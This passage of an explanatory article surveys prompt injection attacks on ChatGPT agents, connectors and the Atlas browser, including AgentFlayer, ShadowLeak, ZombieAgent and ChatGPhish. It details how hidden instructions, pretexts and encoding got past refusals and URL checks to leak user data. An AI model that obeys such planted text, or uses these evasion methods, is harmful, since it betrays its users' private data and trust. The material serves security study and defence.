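# Independent prompt injection exploits against ChatGPT agents, connectors and the Atlas browser

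## How ChatGPT's agents came to read private data and untrusted text together

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, which changes what the model does. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts this text in content that the model reads for its user, such as an email, a shared file or a web page, instead of typing it into the chat window.

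When ChatGPT could only converse, an attacker had little to gain beyond the conversation itself. Since January 2025 OpenAI has added a series of agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser or an email search. OpenAI has also built connectors, which let ChatGPT read from, and sometimes act in, outside services such as Gmail or Google Drive. An agent with a connector can read both a person's private messages and web pages written by strangers during the same task. Security researchers outside OpenAI soon found that planted text could make these agents act against their users' interests. In many cases the agent exfiltrated private data, which means it moved the data to a place the attacker could read.

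### One stream of text

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the weakness to what makes language models useful, which is that they follow instructions written in ordinary language. They do this wherever the instructions come from. When a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page, the software around the model joins OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page end to end. The model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it uses to handle all text. Labels can mark where the page begins, and training can teach the model to give page text less authority. These measures make the model less likely to obey the page, but a sentence in the page can still act as a command.

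Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a database command, the visitor can make the database run commands by typing them into the input. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as code. Language models have no separate channel for untrusted text. Their output also varies from run to run, so a model that ignored a malicious email yesterday may follow it today, or may follow the same request in different words. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, saying that 95 per cent is a failing grade in web security. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says more mildly that the nature of the attack makes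 deterministic guarantees of security "challenging".

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tricks the model, typically into giving an answer that its maker has forbidden. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company behind the model. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem. In the indirect attacks on ChatGPT, the user is the victim and may have done nothing unusual.

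### One email in an inbox

Suppose Anna has connected her Gmail account to ChatGPT and asks it to summarize her eleven unread messages. Ten are ordinary. The eleventh is from a stranger and looks like a delivery notice. Where Anna is unlikely to look, it contains instructions for an AI assistant to find a number in another message in her mailbox and send it to a given web address.

ChatGPT first searches the mailbox, and the text of all eleven messages is added to the model's input after Anna's request. If the model treats the stranger's passage as part of its task, it searches again, this time for the message in which Anna sent her landlord her passport number. The connector allows this because Anna gave it access to the whole mailbox and nothing in the search shows who prompted it. The agent then opens the web address from the stranger's email, with the passport number added to the end.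 The attacker runs the server at that address and finds the number in its log of visits, while Anna receives a tidy summary of her mail.

OpenAI explains the risk with nearly the same scenario, as a hypothetical. The user also asks for a summary of unread email, and a malicious email gets the agent to forward tax documents to the attacker.

The agent could leak the passport number only because it had access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Without the connector, the agent cannot find the passport number. If ChatGPT reads only what Anna wrote herself, it never sees a stranger's instructions. If the agent cannot contact any outside address, it may still follow the instructions in the email, but the number stays inside the conversation.

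A single tool can meet more than one of these conditions. A mailbox holds private data, and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. If the agent can also send mail, the mailbox alone is enough for an attack. Of these conditions, the ways an agent can send data out are the hardest to list completely. Willison mentions calling other programs, loading an image and offering the user a link. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), a survey of the exploits that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in the first half of August 2025, adds any tool that can trigger a domain name lookup.

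In a client-side leak, the user's browser or app sends out the data when it displays ChatGPT's answer, for example in a request to fetch an image, as in the AgentFlayer attack on connectors. In a service-side leak, such as ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers send the data instead.

Willison's list of such exploits goes back to April 2023 for ChatGPT itself and May 2023 for its plugins, an earlier way of linking it to other services, and also covers more than a dozen products from other companies. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all of these, usually by closing the particular route through which the data had left. But in his survey two months later, mostly of coding tools, he reported that in an "alarming number" of Rehberger's cases the vendor had been told of the flaw and still had not fixed it after 90 or 120 days. Closing a route protects the data without changing the model,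 which is still as likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email, so data could leak again if someone finds another route.

The three conditions describe only data theft. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied one of the agents, also lists unintended actions and wrong answers among the possible results of prompt injection. An agent that deletes a user's folder on a stranger's instructions, for example, causes harm without leaking any data.

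### What "zero-click" means

Researchers describe several attacks on ChatGPT as zero-click, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything from the attacker, though the victim usually does have to do something. Anna opened no attachment, followed no link and may never have looked at the stranger's email, but she did ask ChatGPT for a summary. The passage in the email had no effect until somebody gave ChatGPT a task that involved reading it.

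Unlike ordinary phishing, prompt injection does not require the victim to make a mistake. Summarizing a user's mail is an intended use of the product, so the usual advice about suspicious links does not help. OpenAI advises against requests as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude gives planted text more influence. It recommends specific tasks instead, which make attacks harder but do not remove the risk.

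Newer features let ChatGPT start a task without a new request from the user. According to OpenAI's help page about connected apps, eligible users can set up a task that runs whenever there is a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel, or activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. In principle, an attacker's email can then start the run that reads it, even while the user is asleep. The task can still reach only what the app's permissions allow, and it pauses if an action requires approval.

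### The products, from Operator to Workspace Agents

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent with its own browser, which works from screenshots and can type, click and scroll. Operator could meet all three conditions from the start, but only if the user gave it access to private data by taking over the remote browser and logging in to a site. OpenAI said that it had designed Operator to detect and ignore prompt injections, and that a second model monitored it for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. Willison's list includes an exfiltration exploit against Operator from February 2025.

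Deep Research followed on 2 February 2025. It searches and reads for 5 to 30 minutes, then writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), at launch it could use the open web and files the user uploaded. It therefore read a lot of untrusted text alongside any private material the user had attached. OpenAI already planned to connect it to subscription-based and internal sources.

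SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT access to cloud-based documents and third-party research tools* (2025), published on 4 June, reported connectors for Box, Dropbox, Google Drive, OneDrive and SharePoint, along with support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging outside tools into language models. Thurrott, a technology news site, quoted OpenAI as saying that Deep Research could read and cite internal sources "alongside the web". This is useful to a company that wants a report on its market, but it also made it routine for one task to combine private files with strangers' web pages. Previously, the user had to upload each file by hand. Willison published his warning about the three conditions on 16 June. His main worry was the Model Context Protocol, because it encourages people to combine tools from different makers.

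On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged its two agents into one, called ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal for running commands and access to the user's connectors. The agent could read information through a connector, for instance to summarise an inbox, but the user had to log in through the browser before it could act on the same site. OpenAI warned in the launch post that a prompt hidden in a web page could trick the agent into sending private data from a connector to an attacker, and it suggested disabling connectors that a task did not need. OpenAI added in the system card that prompt injection could do more harm here than in earlier products, because the agent had more tools available at once. It therefore launched the agent without ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts and preferences for use in later conversations, so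 that an attacker could not extract them through the agent.

Connectors then moved from special modes into ordinary chat. BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts* reported that the connectors for those three Google services arrived there in August 2025, together with GPT-5. Windows Report's *OpenAI Integrates Gmail, Google Calendar & Google Contacts Into ChatGPT* noted that ChatGPT could consult them automatically once a user had enabled them. The user no longer had to select the mailbox as a source each time, and so had one less occasion to consider whether a question should involve it. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI renamed connectors "apps" in December 2025, when it opened a directory of services that ChatGPT could use.

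Atlas, launched for macOS on 21 October 2025, was a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent worked in the user's own browser, where the user might already be signed in to a bank, an employer's systems and a mail account, whereas Operator had worked in a separate browser run by OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other apps on the computer, and the user could choose a logged-out mode. OpenAI warned in the same post that instructions hidden in a web page or an email could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user was logged in, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

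On 10 February 2026, OpenAI began letting users connect Deep Research to any app or any tool that uses the Model Context Protocol. In the same update, OpenAI let users restrict Deep Research's web searches to trusted sites, which reduces the amount of untrusted text it reads when they use the option.

OpenAI introduced Workspace Agents, the latest of these products that outsiders have attacked, on 22 April 2026. A team builds an agent once and shares it. The agent runs unattended in the cloud, on a schedule or in response to Slack messages. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) monitors Slack, support channels and public forums and turns what it finds into tickets for the team. That agent has to read strangers' text while connected to the company's internal tools. The builder decides which tools and data an agent may use and can require it to ask permission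 before sensitive steps such as sending an email. OpenAI also says that built-in safeguards help against prompt injection.

On 9 July 2026, the day OpenAI released a new ChatGPT desktop app, Zac Hall reported in *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* that the company was retiring Atlas. OpenAI wrote in its notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. It said it was moving the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and building on what it learned from Atlas. It gave no security reason for the retirement. SC Media, a security news outlet, called the browser "vulnerability-plagued" and put its life at 20 months, but the closing date is only a little over nine and a half months after the launch.

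The new desktop app has a built-in browser on macOS and Windows. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT can work across tabs there, wait while the user signs in and download files, which the agent in Atlas could not do at launch. ChatGPT asks the user to approve access to a website. OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas but still offers an agent that reads strangers' pages in a browser where the user is signed in. Only new tests can show whether any of the exploits demonstrated against Atlas work in the newer browser.

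## Leaks through images and links that ChatGPT displays

ChatGPT can leak private data without opening a web page or sending an email, if its answer includes a picture from an attacker's server.

### How an image address carries data

ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting that the ChatGPT website or app turns into headings, links and pictures. The notation for a picture from the web consists of a caption and the address of the image file. When the answer appears on the screen, the browser requests the file from the server at that address without the user having to click.

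Websites often add parameters, which are extra pieces of text, to the end of a web address. They can record, for example, which advertisement brought a visitor to a page. A server can return the same image whatever the parameters contain, and servers commonly log the full addresses that visitors request. Suppose the stranger's email to Anna had told ChatGPT to end its summary with an image and to put her passport number in the image's address. Anna's browser would have sent the number to the attacker while loading the image. The image could be a single pixel, so she probably wouldn't notice it.

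In this kind of client-side leak, the model only has to write an answer, so it needs no tool for sending data. Blocking ChatGPT from browsing and sending email therefore doesn't prevent the leak if the app still loads images from any address. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, credits the method to Roman Samoilenko, who built a web page that added an attacker's instructions to any text a visitor copied, so that the visitor pasted both into ChatGPT. Connectors later let attackers steal much more data with the same method.

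### AgentFlayer

Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, demonstrated this at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Its researchers Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer, which also targeted products from Microsoft, Salesforce and Google. Their attack on ChatGPT used the Google Drive connector to steal API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services. Anyone who obtains a key can often use the service in the owner's name.

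Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the full attack. The attacker hides instructions in an ordinary-looking document by writing them in tiny white letters on a white background. A person sees nothing unusual, but ChatGPT receives all the text in the file, whatever its size or colour. TechSpot reported that the hidden passage was 300 words long. The victim uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.

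In the hidden passage, the researchers instructed ChatGPT to skip the summary, search the victim's Google Drive for API keys, and put whatever it found into the address of an image. They gave the request an innocent pretext because ChatGPT tends to resist requests that involve sensitive information. ChatGPT searched the Drive using the access the victim had already given it. Andy Wen, a security director at Google Workspace, told reporters that the flaw was not specific to Google's platform.

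In the first attempt, ChatGPT wrote its answer but displayed no image, because OpenAI's existing check on image addresses, called url_safe, rejected the researchers' server. A later attempt succeeded because the researchers hosted the image on a large cloud storage service that url_safe accepted and that lets customers read their own access logs. When the victim's browser loaded the image, the keys appeared in the researchers' log.

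Some news reports made the attack sound more automatic than this. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that a victim only had to have the document shared with them. According to TechSpot, the keys would leak the next time the victim used ChatGPT with connectors enabled. In Zenity Labs' account, the user uploads the file and asks about it, which still counts as zero-click. A shared file might also reach ChatGPT without an upload if a search of the victim's Drive for something else returned it, but the written account doesn't demonstrate this.

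Zenity (2025) made the wider claim in its press release that an attack starting from an email had given the researchers access to a connected Google Drive and let them plant malicious memories that would affect every later session. The account of the document attack is not evidence for this claim, because it describes no email and no change to ChatGPT's memory.

Zenity Labs showed that the whole chain could work against the real product despite OpenAI's address check. It gave no success rate, so it is unclear how often ChatGPT obeyed the hidden text. The researchers demonstrated the theft with Google Drive and argued that GitHub, SharePoint and other connected services were exposed too. That inference is reasonable because an image address can carry text from any source, but ChatGPT might search some services less effectively than others. The test also required the victim to have stored API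 keys in a file that a search could find.

TechSpot noted that each request could carry only a limited amount of data. This limit would slow an attacker copying a whole folder, but it does little to protect an API key, which is short.

The attacker also has to get ChatGPT to read the document. Zenity Labs pointed out that this would be easier for a dishonest employee than for an outsider. The employee could add hidden text to every shared file they can edit, or send colleagues long documents that people would prefer to have summarised.

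### Why a list of trusted sites was not enough

OpenAI introduced a check called url_safe in December 2023, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported data leaks through images to the company that April. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how the check worked. Before loading an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to OpenAI's servers, which classified it as safe or unsafe. If it was unsafe, the website did not display the image, and the browser never contacted the server that hosted it.

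Microsoft had addressed the same weakness in Bing Chat in May 2023 by adding a rule to the site that generally prevented the browser from loading outside images. OpenAI's approach let ChatGPT keep showing images from the web, but the protection depended on judging each address correctly.

OpenAI did not publish its criteria, so outsiders had to work them out by experiment. When the check was new, Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own website, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT displayed nine of the images. He found no reason why it accepted some and rejected others. The iPhone app also lacked the check, because OpenAI had built it into the website and would have to add it to each app separately.

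The security company Tenable later reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) that the same mechanism covered links as well as images. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, whether a URL passed appeared to depend on its parameters, the content of the conversation, and whether OpenAI trusted the domain and subdomain. ChatGPT left out links that failed.

An attacker can collect data through a reputable domain, because they only need to be able to read the log for one address on it. Cloud storage companies rent space to anyone and often keep their customers' files on a single well-known domain, so the attacker may be a customer of a reputable company. A list of trusted domains blocks most servers that an attacker could set up in a few minutes, including the one in Zenity's first attempt, but it doesn't block trusted sites where a stranger can receive data and look at it afterwards.

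Rehberger had told OpenAI about this weakness in October 2024, months before Zenity's presentation. He had found two accepted domains where he could read the server logs, and one of them belonged to the storage service that Zenity later used. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* demonstrates the leak with a different target, the user's chat history. ChatGPT had a feature that placed material from earlier conversations in the model's input at the start of a new one. A malicious PDF or web page could therefore make ChatGPT put recent chat history into an image address, even if the user had connected no outside service. Rehberger withheld the exact wording of his attack because he did not know whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

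Tenable got past the check by using a trusted search engine's result links, which redirect the browser to other people's websites. The check approved the search engine's address, but the request ended up at a different site. OpenAI later cited such redirects as one reason for not relying on trusted domains.

### From trusted sites to known addresses

Zenity's press release says OpenAI issued a patch after the researchers reported AgentFlayer, but does not describe the patch. Rehberger noticed that the check was no longer visible in the part of ChatGPT that runs in the browser. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he dated further changes to around August 2025 and said they stopped the url_safe attacks shown at Black Hat and in his own series that month. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, an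 advisory on another flaw, also lists improvements to the address check among OpenAI's fixes.

OpenAI explained its newer rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026). OpenAI says a crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts visits public web pages and records their addresses in an index. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether the complete address is in this index. If it is, the address existed on the public web independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If it is not, OpenAI either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

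This rule would have blocked Zenity's image however reputable the storage service was, because an address that ends in Anna's passport number or a company's API key should not have been on the public web before ChatGPT wrote it. OpenAI also no longer has to guess whether a domain's owner is honest. It argued that a strict list of approved sites would cause frequent false alarms because people visit a wide range of websites, and that users who see too many warnings learn to dismiss them.

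OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url. When ChatGPT would send something it learned in the conversation to a third party, OpenAI either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI said the protection also covered pages and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. A user can still send data to an attacker by approving the request, but only after seeing what would be sent.

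The rule makes leaks much slower but doesn't end them. According to Rehberger's post and OpenAI's own paper on the defence, an attacker with many pages already in the index can still learn a little from which ones ChatGPT requests. A choice among 36 known addresses conveys about five bits, or one letter or digit, whereas AgentFlayer sent whole keys in a single request. The method is also harder to use because browsers reuse pictures they have already loaded and requests may arrive in the wrong order. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI could reduce the leak further by preventing an agent from visiting the same full address twice in one session, though he had not tested whether it already did so.

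He raised two other concerns. As far as he understood, ChatGPT treats any address in a user's own message as safe for the rest of that chat. This conveniently lets users paste in a link for ChatGPT to read, but it assumes that the user wrote the message and meant to include everything in it. The check also protects only the parts of the product where OpenAI's developers have remembered to apply it, and earlier versions had been missing from the Mac and iPhone apps.

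OpenAI says the rule is meant only to stop an agent from quietly sending user-specific data in a URL. The company does not promise that the page at a known URL is free of deception or attempts to manipulate the reader.

### ChatGPhish

In May 2026 the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, which describes an attack that exploited the reader's trust in ChatGPT's answers. Permiso's researchers added instructions to a web page, telling ChatGPT to follow its summary with a notice in a set format. They then opened the page in Firefox and had ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the page correctly, then displayed a false security alert saying that someone had added a new device to the user's account. The alert contained a link to the researchers' website.

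Phishing emails often use the same false warning to lure people to a fake login page. But an email comes from an identifiable sender, and the recipient may have learned to distrust such messages. In this attack, the warning appeared in ChatGPT's answer, directly below a correct summary the user requested. Nothing marked the link as coming from the web page.

The researchers also replaced the link with an image of a QR code. On a computer, a person can hover over a link to see where it leads, and an employer's security software may block a known phishing site. Scanning the code with a phone bypasses both protections.

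In another version, the browser loaded a picture through a link-shortening service, which let the researchers record when ChatGPT displayed the answer, along with the user's IP address and browser details. An attacker could use this information to confirm that a particular target had asked ChatGPT about a particular page, and then approach them more convincingly. The records did not include the contents of the user's files or conversations.

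Permiso first tested the attack on a project description on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To rule out a problem specific to GitHub, the researchers repeated the attack on an ordinary web page they hosted themselves and got the same result. They stressed that Firefox was not at fault, since it only passed the page to ChatGPT. Permiso showed that ChatGPT could display a convincing false alert, but did not test how many people would fall for one. Like Zenity, it reported no success rate for the attack.

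Tenable had demonstrated a similar attack in November 2025 that did not require control of the page. Its researchers set up blogs and left instructions in the comments. When they asked ChatGPT to summarise a post, it added a malicious link to the end of the summary. They reported that this worked with both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Anyone who can comment on a popular article could try the same thing, though the site might remove the comment.

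Tenable needed its url_safe bypass to make the link appear. Permiso does not explain how its links and images passed OpenAI's checks. They may have passed through the exception Rehberger described for addresses in the user's own message. If Firefox submits the page's text as part of the user's request, ChatGPT may treat the attacker's addresses as though the user had typed them. Permiso did not test this.

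The newer rule may not prevent the deception, even if it works exactly as OpenAI describes. The attacker writes the link in advance, so its address contains nothing private, and the page can be on the public web long before anyone asks for a summary. Such an address would pass OpenAI's comparison with its index. The image address doesn't contain the user's IP address, which the browser reveals by contacting the server.

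OpenAI handled Permiso's report through Bugcrowd, which receives vulnerability reports for companies. Permiso says OpenAI could not reproduce the problem from the original submission. A revised report was first marked "Not Applicable", and Bugcrowd's records then listed it as a duplicate of an issue someone else had already reported. A duplicate listing usually means the company knows of the problem, but it doesn't show whether the company considers it serious or has fixed it. Permiso's timeline ends with publication on 29 May 2026 and records no fix.

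### Theft and deception

AgentFlayer and ChatGPhish both start with text that a stranger has placed in something the user wants summarised. In AgentFlayer, ChatGPT fetches a secret through a connector and the browser sends it to the attacker, even if the user doesn't read or believe the answer. ChatGPhish needs no connector, but the attacker gets little until the user trusts the alert and follows the link or scans the code. What the attacker gains then depends on the user's next action, such as entering a password.

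Disconnecting Google Drive would have protected the API keys from Zenity's attack, but it doesn't prevent a false alert in a summary. Willison's three conditions for data theft do not describe ChatGPhish well either, since the model needs no access to private data, which the user enters later on the attacker's website.

Andi Ahmeti, a Permiso researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026), attributed the fault to the software that displays ChatGPT's answers. That software presents links and images from a summarised page as a normal part of the reply. Permiso argues for a clearer separation between what ChatGPT retrieved and what it wrote. For example, ChatGPT could show the destination beside every link from the page and load the page's images only when the user asks. Summaries would be less convenient, because links and images are often useful, but readers could judge a link by where it came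 from even when the model had failed to detect the instructions behind it.

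## Leaks through web requests sent from OpenAI's servers

AgentFlayer worked only when the victim's browser loaded a picture. Deep Research can leak data without the browser, because it opens web pages from OpenAI's servers while it prepares a report. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware used this ability to extract personal details from a Gmail inbox. *ShadowLeak*, their account of the attack, also describes the versions that failed.

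### The restriction OpenAI described at launch

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of leak in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for the agent. In its example, a user includes an API key in a question about code, and a malicious web page could then get the agent to request an address containing the key. OpenAI said it had trained the model to resist such instructions and had added a barrier outside the model. It did not allow Deep Research to "navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs", so the agent could not put the key in an address even if it obeyed the attacker.

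OpenAI tried 1,166 attacks on the model after safety training, and two succeeded. Before the training, about 3 per cent of the text attacks and 11 per cent of those involving images had worked. But all of these attacks were designed to change the agent's final answer, for example by making it recommend a website or print the word "hacked". None were designed to make the agent send data anywhere, so the low figures are weak evidence of how well it resists data theft. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set.

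These tests also predate Deep Research's connectors. By June 2025, when Radware reported ShadowLeak, users could let the agent search their Gmail.

### The attack on a Gmail inbox

In Radware's demonstration, the victim has connected Gmail to Deep Research and enabled web search. The attacker sends an email that looks like a routine message about a company restructuring. It contains instructions for the agent to find an employee's full name and address elsewhere in the inbox, then open a URL with those details added to it. The attacker can hide these instructions from a human reader with tiny or white text. The email presents the request as a staff directory lookup, but the attacker runs the server.

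The inbox also has to contain a genuine message with the employee's details. The user then asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and "read and check every source" that might concern a new employee. The agent reads both messages, takes the name and address from the genuine one, and sends them to the attacker's server in a web request without asking the user to approve it.

The attack is zero-click, but the user's request suited the attacker because it covered the right day and subject and told the agent to be thorough. A real attacker would seldom know when a victim would run Deep Research or what they would ask. Radware offers this request as an example and gives no separate results for others.

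### How the researchers found an email that worked

At first, the email told the agent to send personal details to an outside address, but the agent identified the instruction as malicious and refused. The researchers then presented it as something the user had requested, but the agent detected the inconsistency and refused again. Other phrasings also failed.

Radware's researchers concluded that they could persuade the model fairly easily that the task was legitimate, but that getting it to open a suspicious address was harder. The agent searched the web for information about the address instead of opening it. Zenity's attack on connectors did not face this obstacle, because the victim's browser made the request.

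The researchers asked the agent what tools it had and learned of one that opens a web address directly. They also studied the parts of the model's reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, which help users follow the agent's work. These helped the researchers work out what was happening at each step and correct their attack. According to OpenAI, a second model summarises Deep Research's reasoning in ChatGPT.

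When the email named the browsing tool, the agent sometimes tried to use it, but the request often failed, probably because of further restrictions on suspicious web addresses. These restrictions were inconsistent, so the researchers told the agent to persist. Some requests then arrived with the stolen details and others without them. In the final version, the agent rewrote the details in a different notation before adding them to the address, and Radware reports that this attack succeeded every time in repeated tests.

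OpenAI's safeguards therefore stopped the simplest attacks, and the researchers had to develop a better one. But an attacker can refine an attack in advance on their own account, where failures matter little, and send victims only the version that works.

### What "100 per cent" can support

Radware reports a success rate of 100 per cent without saying how many tests it ran. If it ran five, an attack that works only 55 per cent of the time would succeed in all five about 5 per cent of the time. If it ran ten, the same would be true of an attack that works 74 per cent of the time. The figure supports the claim that the final email worked reliably under the conditions Radware chose, but not that the attack would never fail or would work equally well in other people's inboxes.

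OpenAI later reprinted much of the email that Radware had published and reported a 50 per cent success rate with essentially the same user request. OpenAI also did not say how many trials it ran or which version of Deep Research it tested. The two companies may have measured different things. Radware had submitted a more reliable variant the day after its first report, and it describes the published email as one of several that worked. A long unbroken run of successes at Radware would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure if both used the same email and model, because at a 50 per cent success rate, five successes in a row would occur only about 3 per cent of the time.

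Either rate would make the attack useful to a criminal, who could send the email to many people at almost no cost. By publishing its figure, OpenAI also accepted that the attack worked.

There is no public evidence that anyone used ShadowLeak against a real victim. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen this happen, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers also said a business using ChatGPT would find such an attack nearly impossible to detect.

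### Why the outgoing check did not recognise the data

Radware explains the last step by the order in which the agent's parts act. The model first writes the complete web address, then a separate layer of software carries out the request and can inspect it. Because the model had already rewritten the employee's details, this layer received a string of characters that did not look like a name or an address.

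A check of this kind looks for text that resembles personal data, but a language model can convert the same information into many forms on request. The attacker only needs a form that the check does not cover and that they can convert back.

This explanation is an inference, since Radware could see the agent's behaviour and parts of its reasoning but not OpenAI's software. Its account leaves some doubt about which part had been blocking the data, because Radware says at one point that the agent itself would not put the raw details in an address. If so, the email's pretext, that rewriting the data would protect them, may have mattered as much as the change in notation. Training could make the model more suspicious of such a pretext. The software that sends the request needs a rule that works whatever the data look like, such as the test in OpenAI's later link checks of whether an address already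 existed on the public web.

Radware also says it saw no limits comparable to url_safe, the check on images and links, on the addresses the agent could visit. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in February that Deep Research could not visit arbitrary addresses, and with Radware's own observation that requests to suspicious addresses often failed. OpenAI may have relaxed the restriction as the product grew, or the restriction may never have covered every way of opening a page. Neither Radware's account nor OpenAI's later posts on link safety explain the discrepancy.

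### Outside the employer's network

Suppose Anna uses Deep Research on a work laptop, and her employer screens all web traffic from its staff. The employer's software can detect her browser's connection to ChatGPT, which the company allows. It cannot detect OpenAI's servers reading her mailbox through the connector, because that traffic runs between OpenAI and Google. The request carrying the stolen details goes from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's server without entering the employer's network, so no filter on the laptop or the network can block it. With a client-side leak such as AgentFlayer, the employer could at least record the request.

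Anna sees nothing unusual on her screen either, because the agent fetches the page in the background without displaying it. Radware's claim that the user gets no visual cue needs a small qualification, because the published email also asked the agent to include a result from the attacker's page in its report. A careful reader might have wondered about that line, but the attacker would already have had the data.

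Radware calls ShadowLeak the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data, but that depends on the definition. Willison's list includes an earlier data theft through Operator, whose browser also ran on OpenAI's computers. Unlike ShadowLeak, which was invisible to the user, that theft took place in a browser the user could watch.

Radware suggests that employers strip hidden text and suspicious formatting from emails before the agent reads them. It concedes that this is far less effective when an attacker manipulates a trusted agent, and an instruction in plain view, worded like ordinary office business, would get through. OpenAI made a similar point, with the ShadowLeak email as its example, when it compared detecting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it.

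Radware prefers to monitor what the agent does and block actions that depart from the user's request. In ShadowLeak, such a monitor might have flagged the sending of a new employee's home address to an unfamiliar website as unnecessary for a report on that person. However, the employer cannot see those actions unless OpenAI provides a record of them or a way to intervene. Radware was testing a product for protecting agents when it published the research, so it had a commercial interest in showing that older tools were inadequate. The path of the request still supports its argument about network controls.

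### From Gmail to other services

Radware carried out the attack only through Gmail, but argued that the same pattern applied to any connector available in Deep Research. It said an attacker could put the instructions in, for example, files in Google Drive or SharePoint, calendar invitations, customer records in HubSpot, messages in Microsoft Teams, or project descriptions on GitHub.

The argument is sound with regard to how the data left, which was through the browsing tool. That tool opens web addresses the same way whether a secret came from an email or a contract. If the agent had followed instructions in a shared file, the same problem would have arisen for the check on outgoing requests.

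Radware's results are less useful for judging how easily an attacker could get text to the agent. Anyone can send an email, and many calendars accept invitations from strangers. A Teams channel or a customer database usually admits only staff and invited guests, so an outsider would first need an account or help from a dishonest insider. The agent also has to retrieve the planted text during the right task, and services differ in how they search and format their contents. Radware reported no tests of these differences. Its claim that other connectors share the weakness is a reasonable prediction, but its success rate for Gmail does not apply to them.

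### ZombieAgent and the choice of address

OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak by early August 2025. Radware (2026) announced a successor, ZombieAgent, on 8 January. According to Radware's technical account, *ZombieAgent*, its researchers had to get around a new restriction. ChatGPT would now open a web address only exactly as it had received it, without adding anything, even if instructed to.

This would stop an attacker from having the agent attach a name to the end of a link. It relied on the assumption that an address written before the theft could not reveal what the agent found later. That is true of a single address, but if the attacker supplies several, the agent's choice among them conveys information. Radware supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order.

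Rehberger had already demonstrated this idea on Embrace The Red in December 2023, when he spelled the word "hi" through two image requests. He described the method as slow and suggested limiting the number of images in an answer. Radware applied it to pages opened by OpenAI's servers, where the user would not see a series of pictures, and found a way to keep the characters in order.

The fix did make stealing data more laborious. ShadowLeak could send a name and address in one request, while ZombieAgent needed one request per character. That is workable for a password or an account number but impractical for a long document. Dozens of visits to nearly identical URLs on one site should also be easier for OpenAI to notice than a single visit.

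ShadowLeak needed someone to run Deep Research, whereas Radware says ZombieAgent began when a user asked ChatGPT to do anything with Gmail. In another version of ZombieAgent, the attacker put the instructions in a file that the victim shared with ChatGPT. Radware calls this version "one-click" because the victim has to handle the file.

Radware again reported a success rate of 100 per cent without giving the number of trials. This time, Bugcrowd reproduced the attack before publication and forwarded it to OpenAI. The reproduction confirms that the method worked outside Radware's own tests, but it does not establish a success rate.

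### Instructions stored in memory

Besides stealing a password once, the researchers wanted ChatGPT to keep leaking data in later conversations, so they targeted its memory.

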